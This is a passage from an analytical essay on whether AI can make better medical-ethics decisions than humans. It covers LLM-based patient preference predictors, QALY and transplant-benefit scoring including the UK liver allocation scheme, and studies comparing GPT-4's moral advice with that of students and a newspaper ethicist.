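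Group data can also be informative without changing a yes-or-no prediction. In Vilpert and colleagues' analysis, people in Italian-speaking Switzerland were 17.7 percentage points more likely to want life-prolonging treatment than people in the German-speaking part, other things being equal. Most people in the Italian-speaking part would still refuse it, so a predictor that used only region would predict refusal for everyone. It should therefore report a probability, so that the doctor at least knows an Italian speaker is more likely to be an exception.

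In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether an LLM could learn a patient's preferences from examples. They used real cancer patients' answers to generate 50 synthetic patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. This suggests that a short questionnaire could be useful. However, synthetic patients may choose more consistently than real ones, and the study did not compare the model's predictions with those of relatives.

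Earp and colleagues are more hopeful because of a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and used LLMs to simulate them. They suggest that accuracy of "something like 85%" on medical choices would far exceed that of most surrogates. However, the study's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation that did 85% as well would match 68% of their answers, which is the surrogates' figure in the 2006 review. The questions were also mostly about social attitudes, so the study is weak evidence that simulations can predict choices about ventilators.

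A test on real patients would be more convincing, but it is hard to run. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a researcher named Ahmad plans to test models on patient data from Harborview and hopes their predictions will eventually be right about two thirds of the time. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can say what they wanted. The test therefore leaves out everyone who died, including patients who died because doctors withheld treatment, and survivors may judge the treatment differently because it worked.

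### Deciding from statistics about other people

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that population-based predictors rest on "naked" statistical evidence. Mugu and colleagues summarise his objection as the charge that these predictors disrespect autonomy, because they draw on statistics rather than the individual patient's preferences. The same worry arises in law, where if one company runs 90% of a city's buses, a court will usually require further evidence before holding it liable for an accident with an unidentified bus.

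Shalowitz and colleagues' own example shows why the objection is serious. A 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his condition, withholding them on that basis could seem to treat his ancestry as if it were his opinion.

Unlike a court, which can decline to hold anyone liable, the doctor must either give the antibiotics or withhold them. If nobody knows this man's wishes, ignoring the statistics doesn't make the decision any more his own. Shalowitz and colleagues add that a predictor would use only characteristics that correlate with preferences in the data, without assuming that everyone in a group agrees. These replies seem sufficient when there is no better evidence of his wishes. They would not justify preferring the statistics to good evidence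 about him, such as a recent conversation in which he said he would want treatment.

The quality of the statistics also matters. In the survey of German physicians by Benzinger and colleagues, one respondent feared discrimination against disabled people, because many healthy people can't imagine living with disabilities, while people who have them often find that they can still live a good life. A predictor trained mainly on healthy people could reproduce that bias. Another respondent said that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate. Such decisions are presumably among the hardest to predict from group data.

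Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet the statistical objection. It might cite an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family could then read the email and consider whether he still felt that way. But Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, warned that an LLM might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers train the model and that experiments will have to settle it. A revealing experiment would score the model separately on people who disagree with the majority, since a model that only repeats the majority view would fail on them.

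### Preferences that change

A prediction can match what a patient said last year and be wrong about what he would want now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably. If that meant 30% reversed their answer to a particular question, a program that reproduced every earlier answer would be right about 70% of the time. One that matched 68% of the earlier answers would be right only about 57% of the time, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to who changed their mind.

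Some changes in patients' choices come from better information. In *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, patients whose doctors discussed the expected outcomes with them were 1.37 times as likely to choose not to be resuscitated. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss people who overestimated survival were more likely to want resuscitation. A model trained on such answers would learn people's misunderstandings along with their values. If it instead predicted what they would want once they knew the odds, the usual test would count some of its better answers as wrong.

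Earp and colleagues face a similar problem because they want to predict the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even when he would have chosen a different one. If he refused injections only because needles terrified him, they would not want the program to refuse intravenous drugs for him. That may be a sensible aim, but we can't tell whether the program achieves it by comparing its predictions with stated choices. Pursuing that aim also lets the designers decide which of a patient's choices express his values and which express only his fears.

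Relatives also rely on old conversations, and advance directives also go out of date, so defenders can fairly object when critics demand certainty from the machine alone. But whichever method is being scored, we can't be sure what the patient would have chosen, so a lead of two or three percentage points over relatives would mean little.

### Patients who want their family to decide

Some people care more about who decides than about whether the decision matches their preferences. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred a surrogate to decide for them. The confidence interval runs from 17% to 90%, largely because one study reported 2% and the other three reported more than 57%. The estimate therefore shows little more than that many patients prefer this.

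Suppose a father says, "Let my daughter decide, even if she gets me wrong." If doctors overruled her because a machine's prediction was more accurate, he would get the treatment he would have chosen, but through a method he had rejected. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or the predictor. That would respect the father's wish, but many people never complete a directive, so hospitals would still need a default for everyone else.

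*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A more accurate predictor would not change their minds, because its accuracy is measured against the patient's preferences, and they reject that standard.

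### The burden on the surrogate

Deciding for a relative can cause lasting guilt and doubt. Earp and colleagues hope that a prediction would comfort surrogates by giving them something besides their own guess to rely on. Their critics expect a prediction to distress surrogates when it contradicts them, since they may then feel obliged to prove the machine wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that surrogates already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to consider the prediction.

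Letting surrogates ignore a predictor helps them less than it appears to. A son who chooses not to see the prediction may later wonder what it was, and if he does look, he can't forget it. Shalowitz and colleagues noted in 2007 that the few direct studies did not show whether making decisions for a patient was, on balance, good or bad for families. Even an accurate predictor might not ease their burden, so that effect needs its own trial with surrogates facing real decisions.

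### What better prediction would show about ethics

Suppose a machine clearly predicted patients' choices better than their relatives did when both were tested on the same patients and questions, including patients with unusual wishes. Using it for people who had left no instructions and had not asked for their family to decide would give more of them the treatment they would have chosen. Anyone who accepts substituted judgment should count that as an ethical improvement in those cases. But better predictions of what patients want would not be evidence that the machine could make good decisions about who should get a kidney.

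Even perfect prediction would not replace a patient's own decision. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence of what someone wants. When a woman signs a refusal of ventilation, she exercises her right to decide, whereas a program that infers the same refusal from her emails has only made a good guess. If the program inferred that she would accept ventilation, a doctor would not be entitled to override her signed refusal, however accurate the program had been with other patients.

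A better predictor also couldn't settle whether past wishes should always govern. The woman with dementia clearly refused antibiotics in advance, but she now seems to enjoy her days. The dispute is about how much her earlier choice should count against her present interests.

Doctors also have to act on what they know. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' expressed wishes about end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Those patients had already said what they wanted, so a more accurate prediction would not have helped them.

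## Scoring the machine by outcomes

When two patients want the same liver, predicting their choices doesn't settle who should get it. The usual way to decide is to ask which transplant would do more good. An outcome score applies this consequentialist idea by ranking options by the total benefit each is expected to produce. Computers are good at calculating such totals, so the claim that a machine allocates organs more ethically than doctors often means that its allocations have a higher total expected benefit.

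### What to count

The simplest score counts lives saved, but it gives the same credit for an extra month of life as for an extra forty years. Most organ schemes therefore consider length of life as well. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three aims that the NHS considered for its national liver scheme. Need puts first the patient who would die soonest without a transplant, utility the one who would live longest with it, and benefit the one with the biggest difference between the two. With these invented figures, each aim selects a different patient:

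| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 0.2 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Ben | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Carla | 1 | 12 | 11 |

Ali has the greatest need, Ben would get the most use from the liver, and Carla would benefit most. Better survival data would make the figures more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether need, use or benefit should determine who gets the liver.

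Years of life also differ in quality. Researchers count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying each year by a weight for its quality, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). They often get the weights by asking people how much length of life they would give up for full health. If someone thinks six years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain condition, the weight for that condition is 0.6.

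### Helen and Joan

Suppose a hospital can save either Helen or Joan, and whoever it saves will live another 20 years. Helen's years would have a quality of 0.9, which makes 18 QALYs. Joan has a lasting disability unrelated to her present illness, and her years would have a quality of 0.6, which makes 12. A machine that maximises QALYs will save Helen. Joan would have to gain more than 30 years for the machine to save her instead.

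Defenders of QALYs deny that this treats Joan as worth less. They count each QALY equally, whoever gets it, and Joan herself might give up eight of her 20 years to be rid of the disability. The philosopher John Harris replied in the 1980s that such scoring puts disabled people in double jeopardy, since they have the bad luck to be disabled and then lose the treatment because of it. Harris seems to be right. Joan's willingness to trade shows that she would rather live without the disability, but not that she has less to lose by dying, because those 20 years are all she has.

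One remedy is an equity weight, which multiplies the QALYs of people with a special claim. Since 2022 NICE, the body that decides which treatments the NHS in England should pay for, has multiplied QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. These weights are for severity of illness, not disability, but they can show what an equity weight would do for Joan. Another remedy is to credit every added year of life at the same quality, whoever lives it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses the value of drugs, uses a quality of about 0.85, roughly the population average.

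| Method | Helen | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 18 | 12 |
| Equity weight of 1.2 for Joan | 18 | 14.4 |
| Equity weight of 1.5 for Joan | 18 | 18 |
| Equity weight of 1.7 for Joan | 18 | 20.4 |
| Every added year at 0.85 | 17 | 17 |

Whoever sets the equity weight here is in effect choosing the patient. The equal-value method leaves a tie, which the hospital could break by tossing a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs rarely choose a coin toss, even when researchers offer it as an option.

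Equal value is also flawed, because it can score a worse treatment as highly as a better one. Suppose Joan could have either of two operations that would each give her 20 more years, but one would leave her in constant pain. Crediting every added year at 0.85 gives both operations a score of 17, although the painless one is obviously better. The method therefore works only if it separates a disability the patient would have anyway from harm that the treatment causes or fails to prevent. Designers of organ schemes have mostly avoided the problem by leaving out quality of life. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* lists many programs that predict survival, but none that predicts QALYs for organ allocation.

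### The case for outcome scores

Ignoring how many patients survive in total leads to more deaths. If one way of allocating 100 livers would keep 90 patients alive for five years and another would keep 80 alive, anyone who prefers the second has to justify ten more deaths. Constructivists as well as consequentialists can support the first policy. People who don't know whether they will ever need a liver, or what sort of patient they would be, have good reason to want it because it gives them better odds.

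Some evidence suggests that the choice of score matters this much. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built statistical models of survival with and without a transplant and simulated who would have received livers if they were allocated by need, utility or benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, simulation showed that allocating by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and gain the most life years. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* also argues that ranking by benefit could prevent the loss of life years, but acknowledges that some people are uncomfortable basing treatment on predicted outcomes.

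Scores also make trade-offs visible. Anyone can see that a formula includes age, but a surgeon who prefers younger patients may never say so, or even know it. A BMJ blog post argues that algorithms require people to state their values and how much weight each should have. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues distrust predictive algorithms in general, but they agree in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that explicit criteria allow a debate that private judgment does not.

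People can check a score by comparing predicted survival with what happened, or by entering the same imaginary patient twice with one detail changed. Nobody can run that second test on a surgeon making an urgent decision at night. The check is only partial because no patient both has the transplant and goes without it, so the years gained are always an estimate.

These are strong arguments for considering totals, but weaker arguments for considering only totals. The appeal to people who don't know what sort of patient they would be is also harder to make to Joan, who knows she is disabled and that maximising QALYs worsens her odds.

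### Objections to going by the total

John Rawls complained that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. If Helen accepts a painful operation to live longer, she benefits from her own suffering, but nothing compensates Joan if she dies so that Helen can have better years.

Somebody has to lose when there is only one liver, but that doesn't explain why the loser should always be someone like Joan. Suppose the hospital faces 100 such pairs. If it maximises QALYs, it saves 100 Helens, for a total of 1,800 QALYs. If it tosses a coin each time, it saves about 50 of each, for a total of about 1,500. Either way, 100 people live and gain 2,000 years between them. The extra 300 QALYs come entirely from the quality weights, and the hospital has to let every Joan die to get them. A lottery that gave each Joan a 40% chance, in proportion to her QALYs, would produce about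 1,560.

Maximising the total also means using anything that predicts survival. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers whether to include predictions of how patients will behave. If poverty made a patient more likely to miss check-ups, a score based purely on outcomes would lower his priority, whether or not he was to blame.

Another objection is that maximising the total can mean violating a patient's rights. If a competent patient refuses an operation that would give her 18 QALYs, forcing it on her seems to score 18 and respecting her refusal 0. Defenders of scoring answer that forced surgery would frighten other people away from hospitals, which would lower the total in the long run. They are probably right about the effect, but their answer makes the wrong done to her depend on whether other people hear about it. A better answer is to rule out forced treatment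 first and score only the remaining options. The British liver scheme does something like this, since a patient can decline a liver, which then goes to the next person. But the scores then show only which permissible option does the most good, and the limits on what is permissible need a separate defence.

Totals also allow many tiny benefits to outweigh a huge loss, much as enough late test results can outweigh a forced ventilation. If a mild headache lowers quality by 0.01 for a day, Helen's 18 QALYs are worth the same as preventing 657,000 headaches, and with one more headache the painkillers score higher. A similar problem arose in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranked treatments for the state's Medicaid programme by cost and benefit. Their draft placed capping teeth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal without treatment, because capping a tooth was so cheap, and they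 rewrote the list. Some philosophers would let benefits add up only when each is roughly comparable to the loss. That fits most people's judgments about headaches, but it requires a cutoff for what counts as comparable, and any exact cutoff looks arbitrary.

The last objection concerns goods that are hard to count. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), British liver charities complain that the national score leaves out quality of life on the waiting list. One patient they quote itched so constantly that sleep was almost impossible. Another, who waited over three years and had to stop work, said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." A patient who would survive the next five years with or without a transplant gains nothing on a five-year survival score. If the transplant raised his quality of life from 0.3 to 0.8 over those five years, he would gain 2.5 QALYs. So the quality weights that count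 against Joan would help him. The charities accept that comparing quality of life across different liver diseases is difficult.

Waiting time is easy to measure, but the British scheme ignores it for most patients. The British Liver Trust says that, according to research, counting it does not serve the aims of need, utility or benefit. That is a good reason to ignore it only if no other aims matter. Someone can believe that three years on the list give a patient a claim to a liver without believing that he will live longer.

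### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

The UK has used an outcome score to allocate donated livers since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aim as more life years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died of a brain injury, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each adult on the national list with chronic liver disease or the most common liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation. The program uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to predict survival with and without the transplant, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. The patient with the highest score is offered the liver. The scheme excludes livers from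 donors whose hearts had stopped, which make up about half of donated livers.

The program looks only five years ahead, because longer follow-up data were not readily available when the designers built it. Suppose a woman of 30 would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a man of 65 would live 0.7 years without it and 12 with it:

| | Woman of 30 | Man of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime gain | 32.6 years | 11.3 years |
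| Gain within five years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The man gets the liver, although the woman would gain almost three times as much life from it. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

Modelling with records from Scotland's liver transplant unit shows the same pattern. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although their disease was equally severe on the usual measure. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost identical (1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger), because the score counts at most five years of survival, which leaves little room for differences. The gap in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the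 score mostly measures need, although its designers had justified it on the grounds that it takes survival after the transplant into account.

Favouring patients who would die sooner can be defended, and someone who thinks need should come first may welcome the result. But the NHS did not choose that aim, and nobody had defended it to the younger patients who lost out.

How badly younger patients lost out is disputed. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. Those figures show that some young patients did score high enough, but not whether young patients got a fair share, which depends on how many were waiting. TechInformed's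 *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Younger patients had also waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, so the score did not create the whole gap.

The error about cancer is harder to defend. Attia and colleagues report that patients with liver cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. They left the list through death or deterioration 1.58 times as often as patients with chronic liver disease alone. The researchers then added cancer to simulated patients who didn't have it. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the program predicted that cancer would make them live longer without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest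 this happened because the designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. That could explain a pattern in the data, but it can't justify predicting that the same patient would live longer with a tumour than without one.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 to correct the problem with cancer. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, but it kept the five-year limit.

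The overall results are less impressive than the simulations. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% to 11%. Survival a year after the transplant did not change significantly. Narayanan and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which the scheme saved more lives than the old one, but they suspect that national sharing or a better measure of need explains this. The scheme replaced regional sharing and changed the formula at the same time, and the pandemic followed two years later, so comparing results before and after can't isolate the formula's effect.

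A formal review in 2025 recommended more than adjusting the estimates. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft from that September, endorses recommendations for a simpler score based on need, including quality of life, with an appeals process and no unadjusted use of age. The charity also complains that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR*, from late 2025, reports that the organisation's statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review.

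### Composite scores and pandemic triage

American transplant officials have tried to include more than survival. Their composite allocation score for lungs, which began in March 2023, gives up to 100 points. Up to 25 are for urgency and 25 for expected survival over the five years after a transplant. Another 15 go to patients who are hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies, 25 to children and people who once donated an organ, and 10 to patients the lungs can reach easily. The score is meant to balance several values openly, and a patient with a low expected benefit can still come first.

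The moral question is now how to weight the criteria. Suppose urgency and survival are each worth up to 25 points. Omar has 20 for urgency and 10 for survival, Peter has 10 and 19, and they are equal on everything else, so Omar leads 30 to 29. If officials changed the maximums to 20 for urgency and 30 for survival and rescaled the scores to match, Peter would lead 30.8 to 28. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) observes that medicine has no single correct weighting of its values, so no survival data could show that either set of weights is right.

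The lung score also had an unforeseen effect on patients with blood type O. Early monitoring showed encouraging results for deaths on the waiting list, but these patients were getting fewer transplants than expected. They can receive only type O lungs, which can also go to patients of every other type. Officials gave them more points in September 2023, about six months after the score took effect. They could act that quickly because they were tracking results by blood type as well as in total. American liver allocation has a further safeguard that the British scheme lacked. OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes how transplant programs can ask a review board for an exception score.

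During the pandemic, hospitals needed a rule for allocating ventilators within hours. Many American plans aimed to save the patients most likely to survive and relied on the SOFA score, which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. In 2021 Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues checked SOFA against hospital records and found that it overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, so it would have wrongly lowered their priority. Part of the cause was creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that is often higher in Black patients for reasons unrelated to the acute illness. Leaving it out reduced the error. Few hospitals seem to have formally refused anyone a ventilator under these plans, so the evidence is mostly about what the score would have done.

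England had a similar problem in March 2020, when NICE advised doctors to consider a frailty scale in decisions about intensive care. The scale depends partly on how much help a person needs with daily life. A healthy young man with a learning disability could therefore count as frail, although his need for help has little bearing on whether he would survive on a ventilator. Disability groups objected, and within days NICE advised doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities. NICE could make this change without giving up the aim of saving the most lives, because the scale predicted survival poorly in those patients.

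### When the score is both target and test

Suppose a company builds a machine to maximise the five-year gain from each liver, then offers its high five-year gains as proof that it decides more ethically than surgeons. If the company calculates those gains from the machine's own predictions, no surgeon can outscore the machine. It always picks the patient with the highest predicted gain, so a surgeon who agrees with it ties and one who disagrees scores lower. When an expert panel's decisions are the answer key, the panel has the same advantage over the machine.

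In the example of the woman of 30 and the man of 65, the machine chooses the man and scores 4.3. A surgeon who chooses the woman scores 2.6, and the company records this as a human error that lost 1.7 years. Over the patients' lifetimes, the surgeon's choice gains 21.3 more years than the machine's.

Using observed survival instead of the machine's predictions would reveal some errors. If a program wrongly predicts that cancer patients will do well without a transplant, their deaths will eventually show the mistake. But even perfectly accurate data on five-year survival can't show that five years is too short a period to measure, because the years the young woman would have gained come later.

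The same limit applies to ordinary validation. *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes an American score for liver cancer patients. Researchers built the score on half of a group of 30,565 patients and tested it on the other half, where it correlated strongly with five-year survival benefit. This is good evidence that the score measures what its designers intended, but it is no evidence that a liver should go to the patient with the largest five-year benefit. Likewise, a benefit score that gains the most life years in a simulation has done what it was built to do, so its effect on waiting-list deaths is more informative.

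People found the faults in the British score by looking at things other than its total. Attia and colleagues compared deaths by diagnosis and changed one detail at a time in hypothetical patients. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, found the age bias with a web calculator that a surgeon's team had built. According to Narayanan and colleagues, NHS staff had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the algorithm, and her doctors could not override it.

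## Asking people to rate the machine's moral advice

Researchers can't use outcome scores to judge much moral advice because it has no result they can count, such as years of survival. Suppose a son asks a doctor not to tell his mother that she has cancer, and the doctor asks a chatbot what to say to him. Researchers can show people the chatbot's reply alongside a human's and ask which is better. "Better than humans" then means that people prefer the machine's advice.

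### The comparative moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a computer by whether people who question it can tell its answers from a human's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this test to morality in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). A forum post, *Sponsor a "morality turing test" contest*, quotes the main passage. The simplest version of their test limits the conversation to moral questions. In a second version, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine actually did in morally significant situations, without any clue to which is which. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than they would by chance.

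Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that a machine could fail this test because it behaved better than a human. If doctors sometimes forget to ask a confused patient's daughter what her father would want, and the machine never forgets, a judge could learn to recognise the machine by its reliability. They therefore proposed the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges don't identify it as the less moral one.

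They had doubts about this version too. A machine could pass on its overall record even if a few of its actions were far worse than anything the human did, which is the problem of grave errors again. They also thought that matching humans might be too low a standard, since people often behave badly. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) develop the second point in *Issues in robot ethics*, arguing that a machine that merely passed for human could be just as fallible, and that we should demand more of it.

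In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that all tests of this kind reward imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly towards an answer they happen to accept. Arnold and Scheutz would instead use verification, which requires designers to build a system that represents its norms explicitly, so that people can inspect how it reaches a decision.

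This objection applies only partly to the comparative test, because a machine can pass by being visibly better than the human. But judges can reward only what they recognise as better. A commenter on the forum post points out that a machine could fail by saying something controversial, as one that told cancer patients the truth might have done in 1961. Verification can show that a machine follows its norms, but not that the norms are right. It also works much better for a program like MedEthEx, whose one rule anybody can read, than for an LLM.

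Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that these tests measure how well a machine talks about morality, when morality is mainly about what one does. Someone who says that it is right to help people in need may never help anyone. The objection is serious if the machine controls a ventilator, but it matters less if the machine only gives advice. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. Probably the best reason for having some test of this kind comes from Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who point out that performance is all we can observe when we judge a person or a machine.

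### GPT-4 against undergraduates

The comparative test was mostly a thought experiment for more than twenty years, until Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a version with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has long since replaced it.

The researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. They asked GPT-4 the same question, with a length limit, and kept its first answer. A sample of 299 American adults completed the survey, and the analysis covers 286 of them. Participants read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with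 more, and they could always say they had no preference.

GPT-4 scored higher on seven of the ten questions. Participants rated it more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, thought its answers came from the better person, and agreed with it more. Their ratings showed no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

GPT-4's lead was smaller than this list suggests. Each participant's score on a question ranged from −10 (preferring GPT-4 in all ten pairs) to +10 (preferring the student in all ten). The median was −3 for intelligence but only −1 for trustworthiness and for virtue. A participant who found GPT-4 more trustworthy in four pairs, the student in three, and neither in the other three would score −1.

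The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Depending on the pair, between 58% and 82% chose correctly. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the test of being indistinguishable from a human, the combination that Allen, Varner and Zinser had in mind. It's less clear that participants recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better. Participants most often cited word choice and length as clues, and GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter longer than the students'.

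None of the ten acts was medical. They included shooting a dog, eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In another, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passerby at gunpoint. The student wrote that this was wrong because the man had hurt an innocent person to feed his addiction, and GPT-4 wrote that it violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both condemned the robbery, so a participant who preferred GPT-4's answer preferred its explanation of a verdict that nobody disputes. The comparison was also with philosophy beginners, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would do better than a doctor or an ethics committee.

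Aharoni and colleagues don't claim that it has. They worry that people will accept harmful moral guidance because it sounds good. Their participants were more cautious, at least in the abstract. They rated their willingness to consult a chatbot for moral advice at an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### GPT-4 against a newspaper ethicist

Professional advice is a harder standard for a machine to beat than advice from ordinary people. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column, and at least three teams have compared his advice with a machine's. Howe and colleagues (2023) found that people thought better of ChatGPT's advice than of advice from several professional sources, including this column, and could not tell which was which. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's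 and above that of ordinary Americans. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns in Dillion's comparison appeared before the cutoff date of GPT-4o's training data, so the model may have been trained on them.

Meincke and colleagues avoided the problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model, so that an obvious difference in style would not decide the result. For a pilot study in autumn 2023, they recruited 187 people: 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 18 experts (academics and clergy), 17 of whom replied.

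Some participants saw one piece of advice at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be chance. Others saw both replies to a dilemma, unlabelled, and had to choose the more useful:

| Who chose | Share of choices for GPT-4 | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% | 0.003 |
| Business students | 51.3% | 0.72 |
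| Experts | 55.5% | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 57% | 0.035 |

(The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no real preference.)

The most quotable figure, 57%, comes largely from the public. Only 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval for them runs from roughly 34% to 75%. The data are therefore compatible with experts clearly preferring Appiah, clearly preferring GPT-4, or having no preference. A majority of choices also doesn't mean that the advice was much better. People who find two replies almost equally useful still have to pick one, so a reply that is only slightly better can win most of the choices.

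In the main study, Meincke and colleagues tested whether people would accept a machine's advice once they had seen it. They assigned 642 people from an online platform to three groups and gave each person five of the 20 dilemmas.

| What the group saw | What it had to choose | Share of choices for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
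| Both replies, with their sources | The more useful reply | 53.2% |
| Both replies, without their sources | The more useful reply | 46.3% |

The table compares three separate groups, and the first answered a different question from the other two, so it doesn't show that people changed their minds after seeing good advice. Someone can prefer to *ask* a human and still think the machine's reply to this particular dilemma is more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of wording may explain part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2%.

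The second and third groups had the same question and replies, so comparing them is safer. Naming the sources moved about 7% of choices towards the human, which shows a modest bias against the machine, or perhaps in favour of a professor. People who don't know which reply came from a machine can't be avoiding it, so the study's summary is wrong to describe the 46.3% as what remains of people's aversion to algorithms.

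In four of the 20 dilemmas, seeing the replies made people *less* likely to choose the machine. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest. One was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. So people seem to want a definite answer, at least when the stakes are low. It would be useful to know whether they want one as much when the question is whether to switch off a ventilator. In that case, a definite answer from somebody who has never met the patient may be the wrong thing to give.

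Meincke and colleagues conclude that the debate should move from whether AI can give ethical advice of expert quality to whether people will trust it. They think their results show that AI can give such advice. They defined the quality of advice as how useful people found it, or how often people chose it, and the results do support their conclusion under that definition. But popular advice can be bad, so the question is still open under the ordinary meaning of "quality".

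### Distrust of machine advisers

When other researchers asked people about machine advisers in general, the answers were much less favorable. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. People objected even when the machine's decision turned out well, so fear of bad results can't have been the only cause.

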